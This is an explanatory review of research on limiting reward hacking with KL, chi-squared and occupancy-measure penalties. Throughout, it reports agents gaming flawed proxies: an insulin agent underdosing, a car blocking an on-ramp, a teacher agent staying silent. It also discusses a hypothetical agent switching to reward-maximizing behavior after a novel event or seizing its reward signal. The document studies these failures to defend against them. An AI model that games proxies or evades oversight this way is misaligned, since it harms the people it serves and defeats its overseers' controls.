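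These results cover two models that are small by current standards, and the search reached only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Tens of thousands of samples also can't show how scores behave at probabilities of one in a trillion. A model with a limited text length has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. For practical purposes, it matters whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that an optimizer can reach.

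Stronger searches have since found text with much higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used two versions of their method to find nonsense text that a leading reward model scored at 33.6 and 43.8 points on average. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 17.5, and random text scored below zero. This is a serious weakness in the reward model, but the nonsense text is probably also extremely unlikely under any ordinary reference policy. If the 43.8-point text were as improbable as the best sequence in the earlier search, producing it 1% of the time would again require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would raise the average score about 0.26 points above that of GPT-5's answers. Large reward errors are a problem at small KL divergence only if they are large compared with the logarithm of their rarity.

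In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the tails heavy on purpose. They trained a small language model on scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes. They compared a KL penalty with penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of distances that includes log(1 + χ²) and gives more weight to large probability ratios. They used a stronger reward model that played no part in training as a stand-in for true reward. Under the KL penalty, the stronger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed as the language model moved away from the reference, while the training scores generally kept rising. Under the Rényi penalties, the stronger reward model's scores were much steadier. The same contrast appeared when they left the scores unstretched and trained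 a model to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

Part of the difference may be that the Rényi penalties were stricter, since the penalty strength was the same throughout and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than KL divergence. The paper also proves that a Rényi limit bounds the gain in proxy reward, but the proof assumes tails thinner than any power law's, so it doesn't cover the power-law example above.

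A proxy can also be untrustworthy when its error is light-tailed. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, true reward fell after too much optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward are not independent in practice, because answers that fool the reward model may also have features that people dislike.

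They give a simple case where independence fails. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones. If the noise is large enough, the highest proxy scores go to mediocre answers that the proxy overrates by chance, and strong optimization returns quality to the average. The guarantee for small KL divergence still holds, because it requires only that the true reward be light-tailed.

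### Objections to the theorem's relevance

Designers can bound the proxy. If no outcome can earn more than 1 point, an event that happens once in 100,000 episodes adds at most 0.00001 to the average reward, so the agent has little reason to seek it out. For example, developers have long clipped score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues reply that clipping can distort the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account, so clipping would also remove the deterrent against extreme losses.

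Another objection is that the policies in the proof are hard to reach by ordinary training. An agent that learns by trial and error has to produce the extreme outcomes during training before it can learn to favor them. An event that the reference produces once in a trillion episodes probably won't occur in a billion practice runs. If it did, developers could easily flag a reward of a million among rewards of about 2 as an outlier.

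An agent could avoid this obstacle if it understood how its reward was computed and could work out an extreme outcome without practicing it, or if it practiced in an internal simulation that developers couldn't inspect. Either would require much more foresight than sampling and reinforcement do. The agent would also need a proxy whose extremes it could reach. Those extremes are easier to reach when the reward comes from events in the world than when it comes from a scoring model.

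Training might not settle on the policies in the proof, which are one family among many that score well. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit as training continued, possibly along with true reward. But some common training setups favor the bad outcome. If the average proxy reward passes through a function that levels off, such as an S-shaped curve, the agent gains almost nothing from further proxy reward and does best by shrinking its KL divergence toward zero. All near-optimal policies then have about the same true reward as the reference policy.

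For a hard cap on KL divergence, they offer an informal argument about an agent that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the exploits earn enough proxy reward, the agent can make them more extreme and stay under the cap by letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip back toward the reference. It loses little proxy reward this way, and would lose much more by exploiting less often. They don't prove that training behaves this way.

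### Tails of real losses

Whether this extends to harm depends on how real-world losses are distributed. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to study cyber incidents that hit several organizations at once. Using the number of victims as a proxy for losses, they found a power law plausible, in which an event ten times larger is only 5 to 7 times less likely. They extrapolated that an event 100 times larger than the largest of those years, costing $100 billion to $250 billion, would occur about once every 206 years.

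This tail is heavier than the one in the table. If the size of a loss grows tenfold while its probability falls at most sevenfold, each step up in size adds more to the expected loss than the step before. Without a ceiling on losses, the expected loss would be infinite, and even a density-ratio cap would not limit it. Losses must have a ceiling, but the expected loss then depends mostly on how high that ceiling is. The claims cover accidents and attacks across the whole economy, so they show that software can produce heavy-tailed losses, but not that one agent's ordinary behavior does.

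There is less direct evidence about AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an insurance study, estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. However, the largest losses seem to be growing. The notable case of 2022 was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts, which it blamed on false claims from an AI search feature. Trout and colleagues warn that the losses could become heavy-tailed. A handful of lawsuits can't establish the shape of a distribution, but a falling incident rate would not by itself show that average losses are falling. In the table, the agent's rare event becomes a million times rarer from top to bottom, and the mean stays the same.

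Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, had 21 open-weight models answer 10,000 factual questions and graded each error's severity on a scale from 0 to 4. For 17 of the models, the number of errors fell more slowly with severity than an exponential would predict. Two models had the same error rate, but in the upper part of the scale, each extra point of severity made errors about 13 times rarer for one and about 4.5 times rarer for the other. The scale stops at 4, so these tails are heavy only in a loose sense. The tail in dollars would also depend on how much damage each point represents, which Wang did not measure. If each extra point meant ten times the damage, even an exponential decline in severity would be a power law in dollars.

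To rely on a KL limit, designers would need to know the tail before deployment, when they have seen few or no extreme cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the tail by measuring how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer and extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten.

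In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. One cause of such errors is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. If a model's behavior on common prompts reveals little about its behavior on the rare ones, no forecast from the common prompts alone can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum retrained models so that their worst failures followed the trend of their milder ones. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tests.

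## Insulin, traffic and pandemic simulations: small steps that add up

The previous section covered harm from rare events with extreme losses. An agent can also do harm by repeating a slight change many times. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of departing from its reference at each step, it has a 63% chance of departing at least once in 1,000 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this accumulation in simulations of insulin dosing, highway traffic and pandemic policy. They compared limits on what an agent does at each step with limits on the situations it gets into.

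### Mistakes that compound

The arithmetic comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the copy's errors can compound, so that the bound on its extra cost grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound for a task of T steps that each cost at most 1. If the copy's action differs from the expert's with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits, then

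extra cost ≤ T² × ε

The chance that the copy makes any mistake is at most T × ε, and the resulting harm is at most T. The bound is therefore a case of the total variation guarantee, with T × ε as the total variation and T as the largest possible harm.

With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1,000, which is the highest cost the task allows, so the bound guarantees nothing. A car whose first mistake puts it in a ditch for good spends an average of 368 of the 1,000 steps there. Many mistakes are easier to recover from. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most u × T × ε, where ε is now measured in the situations that the copy itself gets into. With u = 5, that is at most 5. But this helps only if mistakes are infrequent, and an agent whose proxy reward favors the same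 small change at every step makes that change all the time.

Long tasks don't always make imitation harder. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. Such a copy doesn't necessarily need more recordings to reach a given accuracy as the task length T grows, provided that the total payoff has a fixed range and the set of policies the copy could learn doesn't become more complex. Their proof controls the distance between whole episodes instead of single steps. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the copies and the expert didn't grow as the tasks got longer.

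Harm is harder to bound when actions are continuous, such as doses or steering angles. If an expert always gives exactly 1 unit of a drug in some situation, a copy that gives 1.001 units differs from the expert every time. The total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, so a bound based on either measure is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a copy's errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system on its own dampens any single disturbance. For such stable systems, their result covers copies that respond smoothly to the situation, with at most simple random noise; more complex policies did better in their experiments. With discrete actions such as words, errors grow at most polynomially.

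### Where an agent spends its time

An action distance compares what two policies would do in the same situation. An occupancy measure also covers how often a policy gets into that situation. Formally, for a situation s and an action a,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the measure sum to one. With γ = 0.99, the measure mostly reflects the first few hundred steps. An agent's average reward, discounted in the same way, is the average of the reward over its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward under every reward function of this kind, including the true reward that nobody specified.

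Laidlaw and colleagues use an artificial environment with four states to show how much occupancy can change when actions change only slightly. In the first state, both the true reward and the proxy are +1, and in the second both are −1. The agent can't leave either of these. In the third, the good state, the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1. In the fourth, the bad state, the true reward is −1 and the proxy is +1. An agent can move from the good state to the bad state but can't return. If three quarters of runs start in the first two states, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.5 under the reference.

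Suppose γ = 0.99 and the reference leaves the good state with 1% probability at each step, so it spends equal time in the good and bad states. An agent that leaves with 2% probability spends only about a third of its time in the good state. Its true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations, and its proxy reward rises by the same amount. The table repeats the calculation for a longer task.

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
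|---|---|---|
| Reference leaves the good state | 1% per step | 0.1% per step |
| Agent leaves the good state | 2% per step | 0.2% per step |
| Good state's share, reference | 50% | 50% |
| Good state's share, agent | 33% | 33% |
| KL divergence per decision in the good state | 0.0039 nats | 0.00039 nats |
| Total KL divergence, starting in the good state | 0.20 nats | 0.19 nats |

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average action distance can guarantee safety, even if the penalty uses any f-divergence or any increasing function of one. Their proof relies on long tasks. As the task gets longer, the distance per decision shrinks toward zero while the harm stays the same. For each such penalty, they construct an environment that lasts long enough to make the penalty negligible, where some policy improves the penalized proxy while lowering the true reward.

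The total distance, however, is substantial. After 69 steps, the reference is still in the good state 50% of the time and the agent only 25% of the time, a total variation of 0.25. An observer who watched a few dozen runs could probably tell the two apart. The example is consistent with the guarantee for total distance, so it supports the objection only against per-step limits.

The proof also constructs the environment after the designer has fixed the penalty. A designer who knew how long the task lasted could set a heavier penalty. For a penalty on the average KL divergence to outweigh the reward gained by the agent in the example, it needs a weight of about 250 in the shorter task and about 2,600 in the longer one. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty on the discounted total KL divergence from the average reward, a weight of about 2.6 would be enough in both tasks.

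### Why limiting occupancy works

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem on correlated proxies bounds the loss of true reward by the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. The proof is short:

1. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. Call them P and R, with correlation r.
2. Let E = P − rR, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Its mean under the reference is 0 and its variance is 1 − r².
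3. The agent's average of E is the sum of E × (agent's occupancy − reference's occupancy) over all situations and actions.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²).

So an agent can gain only limited proxy reward from the unexplained part, and any further gain must come from true reward. The chi-squared divergence appears because it is the distance that limits how far an average can move when only the variance under the reference is known.

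In the four-state example, the chi-squared divergence between the agent's and the reference's occupancy measures is 0.028. The theorem's penalty is then 0.144, more than the proxy gain of 0.083, so an agent trained with this penalty would do better to imitate the reference. The theorem guarantees that the true reward falls by at most 0.12 standard deviations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a revised bound by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy:

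gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in proxy) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

In the example, this bound gives a loss of 0.083, exactly what happens.

Neither bound guarantees any improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the reference on both proxy and true reward, but their bound never rises above zero, so an agent that maximized it would do no better than stay with the reference policy. For each correlation, they also construct an environment where maximizing the bound leads to the best possible policy. Which case applies to a real task is an empirical question.

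### The simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of limit in four simulated tasks. In the insulin task, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, but the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. In the traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars where an on-ramp joins a highway. The true reward favors short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In the pandemic task, the agent sets the level of lockdown for a simulated population, and the proxy leaves out political costs. In the last task, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered.

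The references for the first three tasks were networks that imitated, respectively, an insulin controller tuned by the simulator's designers, a standard model of human driving, and a mix of real and invented lockdown strategies. The reference for the tomato task had learned from the true reward but took a random action 10% of the time.

The researchers trained agents to maximize the proxy minus a penalty on distance from the reference, and tried 7 to 14 penalty weights for each kind of distance, with five runs per weight. They couldn't calculate occupancy distances directly in the larger tasks, so they trained a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the reference's, and estimated the distance from its output. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight. Higher is better, and the insulin and traffic scores are in thousands.

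| | Insulin | Traffic | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Action distance, KL | −73.4 | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Action distance, chi-squared | −74.8 | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy distance, KL | −48.9 | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 |
| Occupancy distance, chi-squared | −47.6 | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
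| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, the agents did far worse than the reference in every task. In the traffic task, for example, a car stopped permanently on the on-ramp. Cars on the highway no longer had to let anyone merge, so average speed rose, but the commutes of everyone behind the stopped car never ended.

Occupancy limits beat action limits in all four tasks, but the margin in traffic was small. Human drivers hardly ever stop forever on an on-ramp. Doing so probably requires repeatedly taking actions that are very unlikely under the reference policy, so an action limit can catch it.

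Insulin dosing is the clearest case of small steps adding up. Laidlaw and colleagues show an agent that gives doses close to the reference policy's in each situation, but slightly lower on average because insulin costs money. Its patient's blood glucose typically ends up far outside the healthy range.

A made-up example shows how much divergence this might produce. Suppose the reference's doses vary randomly around a target, and the agent lowers the target by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats per dose, and few observers would notice the change from a handful of doses. Over 1,000 doses, the divergence adds up to 5 nats. By then the agent has withheld insulin equal to 100 standard deviations of a single dose, while the standard deviation of the reference's total dose is only about 32 times that of a single dose. A limit of 0.1 nats on the whole course of treatment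 would have prevented this, but it would also have ruled out most useful adjustments.

### Harm or lost improvement

A low score at the best weight could mean that action limits failed to prevent harm, or only that they kept the agent from improving. The full results list the true reward at every weight and include cases of both.

In the insulin task, none of the 21 action penalties led to a median score better than the reference's. With a KL weight of 0.006, the score was −154.5, about twice as bad as the reference's, so a moderate action limit allowed serious harm. A weight of 0.3 prevented this harm but gave no clear improvement. The score was −73.4, and the difference from the reference was well within the variation between runs. Three of the seven chi-squared penalties on occupancy did better than the reference, with scores between −47.5 and −55.2.

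Very heavy occupancy penalties also did badly, with scores below −110. In theory such a penalty should keep the agent at the reference, so the low scores probably come from unstable training or errors in the estimated distance. These problems may also explain some of the poor scores under heavy action penalties.

In the pandemic task, action limits mostly blocked improvement. With a KL weight of 0.006 or more, the median score stayed between −12.2 and −12.4, almost the same as the reference's. Weaker penalties allowed scores of −21 or worse. Occupancy limits helped a little. The best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on state occupancy, ignoring actions, which achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the tomato task, strong action limits allowed a slight gain over the reference, and strong chi-squared limits on occupancy allowed a much larger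 one.

The change from harm to safety could also be sudden. In the traffic task, raising the weight of the KL penalty on actions from 0.0001 to 0.00025 improved the score from −45.7 to −1.33. In the tomato task, raising the weight of the chi-squared penalty on occupancy from 0.001 to 0.0025 improved the score from 0.6 to 9.0. The researchers could choose the best weight because they could measure the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that real designers can't do this. The theorem suggests a weight, but it depends on the correlation between proxy and true reward, which designers would also have to estimate.

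Liu and colleagues found another weakness when they repeated the experiments. Some agents trained with the occupancy penalty still visited states that the reference rarely or never visits, where the penalty should have been enormous. The network that estimated the distance had not been trained enough to detect these visits, and more training greatly reduced them. In the insulin and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues detected no such visits by any agent, but they warn that the network may have missed rare ones. The estimate is therefore least reliable in states the reference never visits, where the theorem gives no protection and the agent could do the most harm.

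None of these agents aimed at a bad outcome. The insulin agent was saving money, and high blood glucose was a side effect. It also learned over about 50 million simulated steps, far more than any real patient could provide. The simulations therefore show that optimizing a flawed proxy through small changes can cause large harm without intent or foresight, but not that an agent could choose a distant outcome and steer toward it with changes this small.

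An occupancy limit already partly limits consequences, because blood glucose is part of the situation it covers. Limiting glucose directly would be simpler, but only if the designer knew that glucose was what mattered.

### Text generation and tool use

For a language model that only writes answers, the choice between action distance and occupancy distance makes no difference. Developers usually treat a whole answer as a single action, after which the episode ends. The model doesn't influence which prompt it receives, so the prompts' probabilities cancel and the occupancy distance equals the action distance averaged over prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for every f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared.

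The two also coincide for KL divergence if each token counts as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The probability of reaching a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The KL divergence between occupancy measures therefore equals the sum of the KL divergences at each token, with later tokens discounted. This equality doesn't hold in the four-state example, because an agent can reach the bad state by leaving the good one at any step.

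Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The chi-squared and KL penalties gave similar median true rewards, 16.9 and 16.8, compared with 16.4 for the reference model and 9.2 with no penalty. But the KL penalty was less reliable. Even at the best KL weight, one run in five did so badly that a judge model preferred its answers to the reference model's only 12% of the time. With the chi-squared penalty, the judge preferred each run's answers 52% to 54% of the time.

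Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to diverge for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Websites and users respond unpredictably, and many different sequences of commands can leave a computer with the same files. Two agents that reach the same files by different commands could be far apart in their actions but close in occupancy. Conversely, an agent could make small changes to its commands that look harmless on average but gradually lead to very different files.

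How much the measures differ depends on what designers include in the situation. If it includes the full log of commands and results, different histories always lead to different situations, and the occupancy KL divergence again equals the discounted total over actions. If it includes only the current files, the occupancy distance can be smaller than this total but never larger, by the data-processing inequality. A strict limit on total action distance would therefore also limit occupancy distance, but it might forbid many harmless differences in how the agent works.

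### When the good policy is also far away

An occupancy limit is useful only if real improvements lie closer to the reference than harmful behavior does, or earn enough proxy reward to make up for the extra distance. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether this holds in four small grid worlds. For each world, they trained a safe policy in a version without the loophole and then froze it. They also trained a hacking policy on the flawed proxy and a good policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty weight on occupancy distance would make the good policy score higher than both others.

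A small example shows how this can be impossible. Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the good policy earns 20 at a distance of 5, and the hacking policy earns 100 at a distance of 10. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight is less than 2, and beats the hacking policy only if the weight is more than 16, so it never scores highest. The hacking policy scores highest when the weight is below 9, and the safe policy does when it is above 9.

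Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten training runs per grid world. They turned each agent's value estimates into a "soft" policy, which chooses an action more often the higher its estimated value, and a "greedy" policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value but chooses at random 5% of the time. The table gives the share of runs in which a suitable weight existed.

| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
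|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | KL or √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but a switch changes the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to +10. No penalty weight worked in this environment, because the loophole raises the recorded reward so much that a penalty large enough to stop the agent from exploiting it also stops the agent from improving.

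The result seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues' success in their own tomato task, but the different references may explain this. Laidlaw and colleagues' reference had already learned from the true reward and was held back mainly by its random actions, so a much better policy was close to it. Opryshko and colleagues' reference, the safe policy, had never trained in the full environment. Their test also ranks only three fixed policies, and an agent trained with the penalty might find a fourth that is better than the reference but not the best possible. The test doesn't show that occupancy limits allow harm, because a heavy enough penalty always favors the safe policy over the hacking one when the two differ in occupancy.

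Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that screens an agent's surprising experiences instead of measuring distance from a reference. Before the agent learns from such an experience, the method simulates further training with and without it. It scores the two resulting policies by the agent's current estimate of reward and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward. But it needs initial data free of hacking, and in the tomato task it also needed a model of the world unaffected by the illusion. It offers no protection if the agent's initial estimate of reward already contains the flaw, as with a boat-racing agent that has learned to value collecting boosts more than finishing the race.

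## A language model held close to its starting point

In the insulin, traffic and pandemic simulations, the reference policies were neural networks that imitated other strategies. A language model's reference is usually an imitation too, since developers start from a model that has learned to predict text written by people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found that an agent can keep its total KL divergence from such an imitation small and still act in ways that the imitated people never would.

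### The gap between people and a model of them

Developers can limit an agent's distance from a model because they can compute the model's probabilities. They would prefer to limit the agent's distance from the trusted people the model imitates, but nobody knows the exact probabilities of those people's actions.

A short proof shows that closeness to the model doesn't guarantee closeness to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, the model takes it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the model exactly. Then

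- KL(agent‖model) = 0
- KL(people‖model) = −ln(0.99) = 0.01 nats
- KL(agent‖people) = ∞

Lowering the 1% can bring the people and the model arbitrarily close together, but the agent's distance from the people stays infinite.

The problem comes from the direction of the divergence that training minimizes. Training a model to predict people's behavior minimizes KL(people‖model), which averages over what people do. This divergence rises sharply if the model gives too little probability to something people often do, but it barely rises if the model leaves a little probability on something they never do. Suppose the model gives 1% probability to a forbidden action that people never take. An agent that copies the model takes the action 1% of the time, but an agent whose reward favors the action can take it every time by moving 4.6 nats from the model.

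### A one-time switch to simple behavior

Better imitation does not fully solve this. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows that even an ideal imitator leaves some probability on behavior that people would never show. Their imitator gives every computer program that could have produced the recorded behavior a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits), so simpler explanations count for more. It then adjusts the weights by how well each program predicted the record. No real computer can fully carry out this method, which is called Solomonoff induction.

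Suppose that some event E now happens for the first time. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's behavior.
2. Write a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to earning nearly the maximum reward.
3. Because E had never happened before, the program and its twin made the same predictions about the whole record. The data can't favor one over the other.
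4. The twin is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is the code needed to recognize E, compute the reward and search for good actions. Its weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
5. Every program has such a twin, so the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. An agent can adopt their behavior at a total distance of at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats.

The agent adds this distance only once, however long it goes on acting afterward. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of Δ as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. If Δ came to 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. A strict limit on total distance would easily block that, but over a million actions it would average only 0.0007 nats per action. The theorem is therefore most damaging to limits on average distance.

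The agent can also wait for a suitable event before switching, and until then act exactly as the imitator would, which adds no distance. Events that are new and easy to describe never run out. For example, the step count reaching one billion is one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so more training data hardly increases the distance that switching requires. They see a parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

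The switch would cause a disaster only if two other conditions also held: nearly maximal reward must require something unsafe, such as taking control of the reward signal away from people, and the agent must be capable enough to find a way to do it. Cohen and colleagues argue that both are plausible for advanced agents, but the theorem doesn't prove either. The theorem is consistent with the guarantee that outcomes differ no more than actions do, because the agent's outcomes stay within the permitted distance of the imitator's, but the imitator carries a risk that the people it imitates don't.

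Total variation would be a worse choice of distance than KL divergence. Theorem 2 shows that an agent maximizing reward within a total variation limit makes an action more likely only if that action maximizes expected reward. This holds even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. Total variation ignores how rare a behavior was under the reference, so the agent shifts as much probability as the limit allows to the highest-scoring behavior. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything the reference never does, but this helps little if the reference is an imitator that gives almost every behavior some probability.

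### The silent teacher

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reference policy was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, which only predicts text. The same model wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

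The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per token, and couldn't make it work. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a hard limit into the agent's network, which gave it a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode and let it choose how much of the remaining budget to use on each token.

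The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges are also short, so many of them fit into one episode. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more. The 10-nat limit was too tight for the change in spacing, and the agent only partly succeeded in keeping the student silent.

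Both agents used most of their budget in the first few replies. A predictive model tends to continue the patterns in a text, so once the transcript contained several empty exchanges, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them. Staying silent then used very little additional budget. This resembles the one-time switch in Theorem 1.

Making a behavior of probability p certain takes ln(1/p) nats of divergence from the starting model. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets an agent do in every episode what the starting model does in about one episode in 22,000. At 20 nats, that becomes one in 485 million.

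Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to statements like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model. Their estimate is an informed guess, because they didn't measure the agent's distance from real teachers.

They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy named first.

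| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens, kept the total budgets the same and trained the agents further. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average distance per token from Mixtral had halved. The switch happens early, so a longer episode mostly adds text after it. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total distance.

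The researchers describe the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad." A silent teacher would probably seem condescending, and nothing worse happened. The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, and the agents switched near the start instead of waiting for an unprecedented event. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because its agent had learned much less than the others.

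The experiment supports the wider objection, since even a limit on total distance failed to keep the agent's behavior acceptable. But the change was small only in measured distance, and anyone reading the transcripts would immediately notice the teacher's silence. A rule requiring the teacher to reply would have prevented the silence, but the agent might have found another way to exploit the reward.

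### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to measure distance from a more cautious imitator. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

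Suppose three models of a driver remain plausible. They give braking a probability of 70%, 90% and 100%, and swerving a probability of 30%, 10% and 0%. The imitator brakes 70% of the time, never swerves, and asks for help the other 30%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models and sometimes swerve.

If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Every ratio in the KL divergence is then at least as large when measured from the imitator as when measured from the person, so

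KL(agent‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖person)

A budget of 10 nats from the imitator therefore keeps the agent within 10 nats of the person. That limit is still loose, because the agent could do in every episode what the person does once in 22,000 episodes.

The main drawback is that the imitator has to ask a human for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that these requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is finite. They also tested the imitator on an invented travel agency, where it had to learn what kinds of restaurants three demanding clients liked. It started with 531,441 possible models of the employee it was imitating. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

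That is about one request per 25 recommendations, which an employer might accept. But the proven bound is far weaker than the test result. With the settings used in the test, and if all models start out equally likely, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 10^50. Each step can add at most 1 to the sum, so the bound guarantees nothing over any realistic period.

The remedy also requires the true description of the person to be among the candidates. Nobody has a practical version for language models. Comparing several trained models, much as consensus sampling does with its k models, might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

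In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another pointed out that people can recognize success at winning a chess game or curing malaria even when they would never take the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that the method could limit superhuman performance. They aim for an agent that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

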